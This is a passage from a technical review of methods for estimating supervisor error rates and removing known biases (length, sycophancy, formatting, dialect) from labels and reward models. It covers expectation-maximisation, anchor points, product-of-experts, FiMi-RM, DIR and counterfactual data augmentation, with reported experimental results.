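If several supervisors label the same inputs, their agreement can show how accurate each one is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for patient records that uses expectation-maximisation, described earlier, to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers.

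A simple case can be solved by hand. Suppose three raters answer the same yes-or-no questions. Their mistakes are independent, and each rater is equally accurate on yeses and noes. Let $a_i$ be twice rater $i$'s accuracy minus one, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect rater. Raters $i$ and $j$ then agree on a share of the questions equal to

$$\frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}.$$

If the raters' accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 percent, the three pairs of raters agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of the questions. A developer who knows only these agreement rates can work backwards. They give $a_1a_2 = 0.48$, $a_1a_3 = 0.32$ and $a_2a_3 = 0.24$, so

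$$a_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

This gives $a_1 = 0.8$, so the first rater's accuracy is 90 percent. Two raters would not have been enough, because 74 percent agreement is consistent with accuracies of 90 and 80 percent and also with accuracies of 100 and 74 percent.

Liu and colleagues prove more generally that three labels per input are necessary and sufficient to identify the supervisors' error rates, if the supervisors have the same rates and make independent mistakes. The labels must also be informative, which with two classes means that the chance of a "yes" depends on the true answer. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops this condition and reaches a less optimistic result. The three labels can also answer different questions. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) studies images with several tags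 and shows that two other tags can replace two more raters if their noisy labels are independent once the true value of the first tag is known.

As with expectation-maximisation, the result does not determine which class is which. In the example, $a_1$ could also be −0.8, which would make the raters' accuracies 10, 20 and 30 percent. Assuming that raters are mostly right usually rules out this second solution for a whole dataset, but not for the inputs where a bias misleads most raters.

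Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose a shared bias misleads all three raters on the same 20 percent of questions, and each rater also reverses a random 10 percent of their answers. Each rater is then right 74 percent of the time, but the shared mistakes do not reduce agreement, so the calculation puts each rater's accuracy at 90 percent.

Language models used as supervisors do share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Wrong predictions of "contradiction" made up 51 percent of these unanimous mistakes, although only 16.5 percent of the items were contradictions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine models were worth

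$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference scores, and the data cannot separate that from other causes.

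### Inputs whose true label is certain

An anchor point is an input whose true label is certain. Patrini and colleagues used anchor points to estimate a noise channel from the supervisor's labels alone. Suppose the supervisor accepts 40 percent of the worst-looking solutions and 90 percent of the best-looking ones. Each of these rates must lie between the supervisor's acceptance rates for wrong and correct solutions. Without known anchor points, those two rates could be 40 and 90 percent, 20 and 95, or 0 and 100. In the last case, the supervisor makes no errors and the solutions' true labels are uncertain.

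The range still limits the supervisor's error rate. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, show that the rate at which a supervisor wrongly gives a label cannot exceed the lowest rate at which it gives that label to any input. Here it rejects even the best-looking solutions 10 percent of the time, so it rejects at most 10 percent of correct solutions. If one of those solutions is certainly correct, the figure is exactly 10 percent. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) chooses, from the channels that fit, the one that makes the true labels as certain as possible, assuming that many real datasets contain clear examples of each class.

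*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) explains that when a dataset has no such examples, more data do not correct the estimate. If the best-looking solutions are only 80 percent likely to be correct, the supervisor accepts 80 percent of them, and the developer concludes that the supervisor rejects 20 percent of correct solutions when the true rate is 10 percent. Some later methods do not need anchor points but make other assumptions. For example, *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) assumes that the error rates depend only on the true class.

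Systematic errors can reverse the estimate. The supervisor described earlier, which gives the wrong answer to 80 percent of long questions, answers "yes" to 80 percent of the long questions whose true answer is no. A developer who picked the clearest yeses among the long questions as anchor points would pick these questions, and would conclude that the supervisor is right about long questions 80 percent of the time. To avoid this, the developer needs the anchor points' true labels from another source.

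Similar inputs can take the place of extra supervisors. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) estimates the channel from the labels of an example and its two nearest neighbours, assuming that all three have the same true label. Liu and colleagues report that this holds for more than 99 percent of examples when the network used to measure similarity was trained on clean labels, and for roughly 80 percent when it was trained on noisy ones, so the higher figure depends on having true labels. The method also needs the three noisy labels to be independent, but a supervisor whose mistakes follow a pattern in the input will often make the same mistake on all three.

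Features of the input can also help if, given the true label, they are independent of each other and of the supervisor's mistakes. Liu and colleagues prove that for two classes, one label per input plus two such features is enough, as long as the developer knows which inputs share the same error rates. If the inputs fall into two groups with different error rates and the developer doesn't know which input belongs to which group, their guarantee requires seven features. In an experiment on photographs with 10 classes and 30 percent wrong labels, the average error per entry of the channel was 14.5 points with features from a network trained on the noisy labels, and 3.7 points with features that were learned without labels and designed to be independent. Length could not be one of these features if it also influences the rater's mistakes.

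### The student's own knowledge

Weak-to-strong training depends on what the student learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. The improvements they found must therefore come from the student's earlier learning and from training that stopped before the student fit the supervisor perfectly.

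The supervisor's labels cannot confirm that the student's knowledge is correct. If the student disagrees with a label, either one may be wrong, and if it agrees, both models may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

### Knowledge that enters through tuning

Sometimes knowledge of the truth enters an experiment without being part of the method, because researchers use true labels to choose the settings. One example is the penalty in the learned-mixin, which Clark and colleagues tuned on the test sets. The strength they chose varied widely between tasks:

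| Task | Strength of the penalty |
|---|---|
| MNLI with added tokens | 0.005 to 0.01 |
| HANS | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA-CP | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| VQA-CP | 0.36 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 2.0 |

The largest value is 400 times the smallest, so a developer could not have copied the value from another task. Clark and colleagues would have preferred to tune on data with a related but different bias, but none of their datasets included such data. They describe this as an important caveat.

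On SQuAD, the penalty improved the adversarial score but lowered the score on ordinary questions, so a developer who tuned on ordinary validation data would have left it out. Clark and colleagues also used their knowledge of the test to design one version of the expert, which ignored pronouns and numbers because the misleading sentences in the test never repeat the ones in the question. With the penalty, training with this version gave an adversarial score 3.5 points higher than training with the version that used all words.

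Validation data labelled by a fallible supervisor are even less useful, because a student scores higher on them by copying the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how much this matters for one setting, when to stop training. On text classification, stopping when accuracy on true labels was highest raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 points compared with stopping according to the supervisor's labels. For preferences between chatbot answers, the gain was about 5 points. They treat stopping on true labels as a diagnosis and say that it is not a valid method.

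They also used the less obvious fact that the two classes were equally common in their test data, which they had balanced. Their auxiliary confidence loss trains the student partly on its own predictions, and it sets the cutoff between "yes" and "no" so that half of each batch falls on either side. Setting the cutoff this way made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

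A fair comparison has to count true labels used for tuning as trusted labels. If a method needs 500 of them to choose its settings, the baseline should get the same 500, either for deciding when to stop training or as training data.

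## Removing human raters' known biases from toxicity labels and reward models

Some of human raters' biases are already well documented, so a developer can build a bias-only model without guessing at the error. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* tested this on 86,000 English tweets, of which annotators who saw only the text had labelled 32,000 as abusive or hateful. Their toxic labels had a correlation of 0.67 with swear words and 0.41 with African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In earlier work, annotators who were told about the dialect labelled such tweets as less toxic, which suggests that some of these toxic labels are wrong.

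The researchers trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, with the learned-mixin method. Their first bias-only model counted swear words. With it, the main model wrongly flagged 43.7 percent of the non-toxic tweets that contained swear words, down from 64.7 percent. Overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 percent. Swearing is often real evidence of toxicity, so the main model probably lost some useful evidence along with the bias. But the test labels came from the same annotators, so some of the lost accuracy may come from tweets where the model was right and the label was wrong. False alarms also rose from 10.2 to 14.0 percent on tweets that mention a minority identity inoffensively, a bias this bias-only model did not cover.

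A second expert took only the estimated probability of each dialect as input. The researchers compared this approach with two ways of filtering the data and with relabelling. To relabel, they had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into the English associated with white Americans. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84 percent of the changes in a sample of 50.

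The table shows how often each model flagged tweets that were written in the dialect and labelled non-toxic by annotators, and how often it flagged tweets by authors who had reported their race.

| Training | Non-toxic tweets in the dialect | White authors | African American authors | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| Learned-mixin, dialect expert | 16.1 | 7.5 | 12.6 | 5.1 |
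| Random third of the data | 16.7 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| Third left after removing predictable tweets | 16.8 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Hardest third to learn | 13.7 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

The learned-mixin narrowed the gap between the two groups of authors slightly less than training on a random third of the data did. The first column also understates the problem, because repeating an annotator's wrong "toxic" label does not count as a false alarm. The gap is calculated without annotators' labels, but using it to measure bias assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

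A product of experts can in principle remove this kind of error, because the error pushes labels in one direction. The dialect expert seems to have had little influence on training, since the main model's F1 score stayed within 0.1 points of its score under ordinary training. Relabelling had an advantage over the expert because it assumed that rewriting a tweet in another dialect does not change whether it is toxic. The researchers recommend improving the labels instead of relying on automatic debiasing, though they warn against using GPT-3's translations in a real system.

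### Is adding two rewards still a product of experts?

As before, the log-odds of a rater's choice are the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. If $r$ is the main model's score and $b$ is the bias expert's, multiplying the odds from the two models gives

$$e^{r_A-r_B} \times e^{b_A-b_B} = e^{(r_A+b_A)-(r_B+b_B)}.$$

A developer can therefore add the two scores for each answer and use the ordinary preference loss. This is the same product of experts used in classification, with "A wins" and "B wins" as the two labels. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' total scores, so anything that raises both totals equally cancels out.

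Shen and colleagues, who applied the method to length bias, print a different formula. They take the logarithm of each reward, add the two, apply a softmax, and pass the result to the preference loss. They can't have run exactly this, because their reward models give some answers negative scores, which have no logarithm. Even with positive scores, a softmax over the two answers would produce values between 0 and 1, so their difference could not exceed 1. The predicted probability that the preferred answer wins would then never exceed 73 percent, however consistent the raters were. They probably added the raw scores, which would give the true product.

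### A small model to absorb length

The 560-million-parameter bias expert described earlier never receives the length as a number, but it can still learn length because the noise in its input obscures the words' meaning without changing how many there are. Shen and colleagues set its learning rate to 1.6 times the main model's, although they describe three times as typical. Both models train on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, which records which of two chatbot answers people chose. After training, only the main model supplies rewards for reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm.

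The table shows the rank correlation between reward and length on HH data, and the average length of the chatbot's answers to HH prompts. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Correlation, ordinary reward | Correlation, product | Length before PPO | Length after PPO, ordinary reward | Length after PPO, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | 502 | 513 | 507 |
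| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | 513 | 689 | 586 |

With Alpaca, PPO made answers 34 percent longer under the ordinary reward model and 14 percent longer under the debiased one. Human judges preferred the debiased version's answers to the ordinary version's 57.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 preferred them 59.6 percent of the time. The debiased version won 54.2 percent of the human comparisons against Alpaca before PPO. There were few human comparisons. Shen and colleagues also report that debiasing produced higher reward scores with shorter answers, but this does not hold in general in their results. With LLaMA, all five reward models used for evaluation scored the ordinary version higher.

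The correlations fell only modestly, perhaps because the expert and the main model learned much the same thing. In one test, the expert predicted 66.6 percent of human choices and the main model 67.5 percent. On a split of the same data, always choosing the longer answer would be right about 58 percent of the time, so this expert must have learned more than length. It may have been larger than the usual expert, because in a separate comparison, the expert's accuracy rose from 56.4 percent at 560 million parameters to 66.7 percent at 7.1 billion.

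The scores after PPO also suggest that the expert learned more than length. On a second set of prompts, the version of Alpaca trained on the expert's reward alone got the highest scores from four of the five reward models. Either the expert had learned about quality or those reward models shared its bias. As the earlier calculation showed, joint training determines only the sum of the two models' contributions, so each model may have learned something about quality and some of the length bias.

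### Fitting the effect of length first

The method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, called FiMi-RM, gives a small model the length and nothing else:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias.
2. Train a small network to predict that model's scores from the number of tokens in each answer. The result is a curve of reward against length.
3. Continue training the reward model with the ordinary preference loss plus a penalty, which is the size of the correlation between its scores and the curve.
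4. Alternate between the last two steps every eight updates, so that the curve keeps up with the reward model.

The small network predicts the reward model's scores, whereas a bias expert in a product of experts predicts the raters' choices. The curve is also never part of the combined prediction. The penalty pushes the correlation towards zero, whatever its cause.

The fitted curve rose steeply to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct short answers too little or long ones too much. The table compares FiMi-RM with such a penalty and with ODIN, an earlier method that trains one output to follow length and another to be uncorrelated with it, then discards the first. The reward models started from Qwen2.5-7B. For the last two columns, each reward model was used to choose the best of eight answers. The win rate is against the model's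 ordinary answers, with GPT-4 as the judge and a statistical correction for length.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 | 148 |
| Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 125 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.1 to 69.8 percent. In a second test, the researchers used each reward model to label training pairs for a chatbot. Labels from FiMi-RM raised the chatbot's win rate from 58.6 to 62.2 percent and shortened its average answer from 254 to 174 tokens. The researchers did not test a product of experts.

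If raters favour longer answers, a perfect judge of quality should disagree with them more often when they chose the longer answer. Similar accuracy on both kinds of pair, which the paper treats as a sign of success, could therefore mean that some length bias remains.

### Hiding length from the reward model

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, introduce a method called DIR that targets the reward model's internal representation of the answers. A small classifier receives the difference between the representations of the preferred and the rejected answer, and tries to predict whether the preferred one is longer. The reward model learns the raters' preferences while also trying to make the classifier fail. Its loss is the ordinary preference loss plus a weight $\lambda$ times

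$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big].$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch, $h_i$ is the difference in representations for pair $i$, $b_i$ indicates whether the preferred answer is longer, and $q$ is the classifier's probability. The bracketed term averages zero when a pair's representation predicts its own $b_i$ no better than those of other pairs. If the classifier is accurate, the sum estimates an upper limit on how much information the representation contains about length. Unlike a correlation penalty, it can also detect nonlinear relationships.

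The preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average, 623 tokens compared with 707. The ordinary reward model still gave longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.533 between length and score on RM-Bench, a test for reward models. DIR had the lowest correlation of the methods compared, but it was still 0.468.

Li and colleagues also ran Shen and colleagues' product of experts as a baseline. After PPO with each reward model, they measured average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the win rate on MT-Bench against the same chatbot before PPO, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval against a version of GPT-4. Each cell in the table gives the result for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first, then for a Llama 3 model that had not yet been trained on preferences. Skywork is a popular public reward model, and ALBM, described below, is related to ODIN.

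| Reward model | Nine tests | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 62.8 / 55.7 | | |
| Skywork | 63.3 / 56.9 | 51.3 / 49.4 | 13.2 / 3.9 |
| Product of experts | 63.1 / 57.9 | 51.3 / 48.8 | 11.4 / 3.3 |
| ALBM | 63.9 / 57.7 | 50.6 / 53.8 | 10.6 / 5.1 |
| DIR | 66.2 / 59.3 | 56.9 / 56.3 | 19.7 / 5.5 |

The product of experts was second best on the nine tests for one chatbot, but otherwise did no better than Skywork. This comparison may be unfair to the method, because Li and colleagues describe it as adding a second output, which predicts length, to the reward model, whereas Shen and colleagues used a separate small model with noisy input.

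DIR's lead on the nine tests also depends more on one test than the averages suggest. With Llama 3.1, most of the gain came from TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 32.6 to 55.9 percent. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the model may have learned to give answers in the expected form. Without TriviaQA, DIR's average gain over the original model shrinks from 3.4 to 0.9 points, and the product of experts scores 1.6 points below the original model.

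### Sycophancy and formatting

Raters also tend to reward sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with users or flatter them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference, and in which people noticed fewer factual errors when an answer sounded assertive.

Li and colleagues tested DIR on an artificial bias. They added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40 percent of their training pairs, using the preferred answer 70 percent of the time and the rejected answer otherwise. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared only on rejected answers. The ordinary reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 82.6 percent of these pairs, and the model trained with DIR did so in 88.6 percent. When the phrase was in 80 percent of the training pairs, the figures fell to 79.7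 and 86.2 percent.

The researchers added the phrase after the raters had made their choices, so it did not make the labels less accurate. The bias is in the dataset, as in NLI, and is not a rater's mistake. Real sycophancy is also harder to detect than a fixed phrase, because whether an answer panders to the user depends on what the user believes and whether that belief is true.

The formatting test did include false labels. In 0.7 percent of the training pairs, the two answers were identical except that one was in bold, and the label falsely marked the bold one as better. In another 1.4 percent, the label falsely favored a list in the same way. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent, compared with 51.2 and 52.0 percent for DIR. A few consistent mistakes can evidently have a large effect when few other examples contradict them.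 Removing the false pairs worked equally well against the bias (49.0 and 52.5 percent), but a developer would have to know which pairs those were.

DIR can correct for two biases by adding a second classifier. When Li and colleagues corrected for length and sycophancy together, accuracy on the 40 percent sycophancy test was 84.4 percent, so most of the gain from correcting for sycophancy alone disappeared. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 39.9 percent with ordinary training to 44.3 percent with the length correction and 46.9 percent with both corrections.

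### Comparisons from 2026

Some newer methods correct a reward model after training. *One Bias After Another* subtracts a linear estimate of the length effect, which lowered the correlation between one older model's scores and length from 0.611 to 0.067. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the final layer, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of internal features. It finds the direction in which those features vary with an attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and reduces the weights' component in that direction. For each new dataset, it picks the attributes that most affect the scores.

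Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. Retraining with an earlier data-augmentation method reached 56.8 percent, and retraining on pairs with deliberately altered attributes reached 54.5 percent. Liu and colleagues did not compare these methods with a product of experts. They make each edit as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out preference labels by more than a set amount. If those labels contain the bias, a correct edit lowers measured accuracy, so this rule may keep the edit too weak.

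Lamparth and colleagues found that a low overall correlation between reward and length can be misleading. They tested an earlier correction that, like FiMi-RM, fits a curve of reward against length. Across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the *same* prompt, however, the average rose to 0.116. The correlation within a prompt matters more because a chatbot chooses only between answers to the same prompt. FiMi-RM's penalty also pools answers to different prompts, although its accuracy on pairs shows that it did change comparisons within a prompt.

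Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The penalty may discourage models from expressing doubt, because they often write more when they are unsure. A preference for brevity could also favour sycophancy. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

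Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of bias correction, and none measured enough other biases to rule out this kind of shift. Twelve of them, including those on FiMi-RM and on Shen and colleagues' product of experts, reported better chatbots but did not establish whether the shift had occurred.

### When longer answers deserve to win

All these methods risk removing the legitimate part of raters' preference for longer answers. The steep part of FiMi-RM's curve, below 100 tokens, may partly reflect answers that really were too short. The FiMi-RM paper questions whether the ideal correlation between preference and length is zero.

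Most methods let a developer choose only how strong the correction should be. Raising DIR's $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs from 47.9 to 64.4 percent, but lowered it from 88.9 to 74.9 percent on easy pairs, where style favours the right answer. Accuracy on RewardBench, another general test, also dropped sharply. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted training pairs by length alone. Accuracy rose by 30 points on hard pairs, to 72.0 percent, and fell by 41 points on easy ones, to 46.3 percent, so the reward model preferred the wrong answer more often than not when length favoured the right one. This reweighting was an untuned control, so a milder version might have done better.

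ALBM tries to keep the deserved part of the reward for length. Like ODIN, it splits the reward into a quality score and a length score, but it then adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt. According to Lamparth and colleagues' review, GPT-4o preferred the resulting chatbot's answers in 37 percent of comparisons and an uncorrected chatbot's in 28 percent. The answers averaged 228 and 261 tokens, respectively. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, ODIN and length-balanced training data more than doubled the failure rate.

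That failure rate is calculated as if the annotators were right to prefer the longer answer, which is the point in dispute. A prompt-dependent weight trained on the raters' choices also has the same problem as the learned-mixin's weight. It will be high both for questions that need a long answer and for questions that raters cannot check and so judge by length. Correct answers could distinguish the two kinds of question, but open-ended questions usually have no answer key.

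## Counterfactual examples against a known heuristic

Most of the methods so far change the loss and leave the training examples as they are. A developer who knows which heuristic the student might learn can instead add counterfactual examples, which are copies of training examples edited so that the heuristic fails on them.

A *cue edit* changes the feature that the heuristic uses but not the correct answer, and a *truth edit* does the reverse. The table shows an example of each for word overlap in NLI, with the premise "The lawyer saw the actor in the lobby."

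| Hypothesis | Edit | Words shared with the premise | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saw the actor | None | All | Entailment |
| The actor saw the lawyer | Truth edit | All | Non-entailment |
| The attorney spotted the performer | Cue edit | Only "the" | Entailment |

Adding the truth edit makes full overlap occur with both labels, and adding the cue edit makes entailment occur with both high and low overlap. If a developer added a truth edit of every training example, overlap would no longer predict the label, and a bias-only model given only the overlap would assign each label a probability of 50 percent.

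### Swapping subject and object

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, made truth edits automatically. They took MNLI hypotheses with a subject, a verb and an object, used each as a new premise, and swapped its subject and object for the new hypothesis. They labeled all these pairs "neutral" by rule. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of them to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set. The table shows accuracy on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap.

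| HANS examples | No added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed, reordered words | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Non-entailed, continuous stretch | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Non-entailed, clause or phrase | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Entailed, reordered words | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84 percent. The 405 pairs are about 0.1 percent of the training set. BERT also improved on sentence types that the swaps did not target. With the largest set, accuracy on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses rose from 33 to 83 percent. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had already learned much of the relevant grammar in pretraining and needed only a few examples to start using it. BERT did not learn to handle passive sentences, where accuracy rose only from 1 to 13 percent.

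Keeping the cue fixed seems to matter. When the researchers paired the swapped hypothesis with the original MNLI premise, which often uses different words, accuracy on examples with reordered words reached only 44 percent.

Bias-only models did somewhat better than counterfactual examples on HANS as a whole. Min and colleagues' best result was 65 percent, from a mixture of swaps and passive sentences, while the three bias-only methods they list scored 66 to 69 percent. Liu and colleagues doubled MNLI with cue edits, paraphrasing each hypothesis by machine translation into German and back. This raised HANS accuracy from 63.8 to 66.5 percent, while a product of experts with a word-overlap expert reached 71.0 percent. The average score on four general test sets fell from 58.0 to 57.7 with paraphrasing and to 56.6 with the product of experts.

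### Edits written by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit about 1,670 SNLI training pairs. Workers rewrote each hypothesis to fit the other two labels, changing as little as possible, and separately did the same for each premise. Three other workers checked each new pair. The originals and the edited pairs together came to 8,300. The premise edits counter the shortcut of predicting the label from the hypothesis alone, because the same hypothesis then appears with all three labels.

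A classifier that read only the hypothesis got 60.2 percent of ordinary test pairs right after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0 percent after training on the edited set. Training BERT on the edited set instead of the ordinary one raised its accuracy on edited test pairs from 55.4 to 67.1 percent and lowered its accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 77.8 to 73.5 percent.

The edited test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so testing on them favours the method. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested on MNLI instead. RoBERTa trained on the edited set did no better on MNLI than RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs, and it did worse on a test that adds an irrelevant negation to each hypothesis. Small edits also produce repetitive data,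 and the edited set had only about 70 percent as many distinct two-, three- and four-word phrases as the ordinary pairs.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the failure to narrow edits. If workers always change the label by changing the verb, a student can learn to check only the verb and miss a change from "two children" to "three children". To test this, they trained RoBERTa on edits that only inserted words. It scored 79.3 percent on other insertions and 55.0 percent on edits that changed a negation, while a model trained on ordinary pairs scored 74.9 and 69.3 percent. In a simple linear model, they prove that edits do more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77 percent of the legitimate signal.

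The edits also strengthened two known shortcuts. Contradiction became even more common among pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment among pairs with high word overlap. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7 percent with edited data and 63.3 percent with ordinary data. The workers had instructions to change the truth, but not to keep negation or overlap fixed.

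### Who labels the edited example?

In these experiments, a rule or a panel of workers supplied the new labels. If the supervisor is the source of the errors, asking it to label truth edits can reinforce those errors. After ordinary training, BERT correctly labels only 19 percent of the HANS pairs with subject and object swapped. If it were as inaccurate on Min and colleagues' 1,215 swapped pairs, it would label about 980 of them "entailment", and these wrong labels would add to the training evidence for the heuristic.

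The developer therefore needs trusted labels or an edit whose effect is known in advance. Rules about an edit's effect are sometimes wrong too. For example, a rule that swapping subject and object removes entailment would mislabel "the buyer met the seller" and "the seller met the buyer", since the first probably implies the second. Liu and colleagues had a strong model label many of the pairs they made by swapping premise and hypothesis. Human annotators agreed with 84 percent of the labels in a sample of 50 swapped pairs.

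A cue edit needs no new label. The developer can require the student to give both versions of an answer the same score, for example by treating them as a tie. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $d = 0$.

The rater's original labels are still biased, but a student that cannot use length may now learn the right preference from them. The rater in the earlier example picks the better answer 97 percent of the time when it is the longer one and 31 percent when it is the shorter one. If the two cases are equally common, the rater picks the better answer 64 percent of the time overall, so the student learns to prefer it. If the better answer is the shorter one in 80 percent of pairs, the rater picks it only 44 percent of the time, and the student learns to prefer the worse answer.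 An exact length expert would avoid this error because it subtracts the effect of length instead of hiding length from the student.

The developer can also copy the old label to the edited pair. In the earlier set of 1,000 comparisons with supervisor error, always picking the longer answer matched 800 labels and always picking the better one matched 700. Suppose the developer copies every pair, pads the shorter answer in each copy until it is the longer one, and keeps the label. The length rule now matches 1,000 of 2,000 labels and the quality rule matches 1,400. The number of wrong labels rises from 300 to 600, but they no longer correlate with length.

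This fails if the student can recognise padding, because it can then pick whichever answer was longer before padding, which matches 1,600 labels. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether models could tell edited text from original text. BERT classified 77.3 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but it hardly beat guessing on NLI pairs.

The developer could also measure the bias by showing the edited pair to the same rater. The rater's odds of picking the longer but worse answer were 9 to 4. If the edit makes the better answer the longer one without changing its quality, the odds of picking the worse one fall to 1 to 36. The odds fall by a factor of 81, or 9 squared, because length used to favour the worse answer by 9 to 1 and now favours the better one by as much. The square root of that factor, 9, is the exact figure needed for a length expert. This method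 avoids the averaging problem described earlier, but it requires repeated ratings of the same pair.

All these uses assume that the edit changes only the cue. In Liu and colleagues' samples, annotators confirmed the original label for 93 percent of paraphrased pairs but only 82 percent of pairs in which a program had replaced words with synonyms.

### Counterfactual pairs for reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used cue edits to measure bias. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features, then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had passed through the same model. When wordiness was the main difference between two answers, people preferred the wordier one 33.7 percent of the time, while four reward models scored it higher 60.1 percent of the time on average. For jargon, the figures were 20.9 and 47.5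 percent.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added it to the rejected answer, keeping the original preference label. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For jargon and lists, they also included some ordinary examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

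| Feature | Preference for the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

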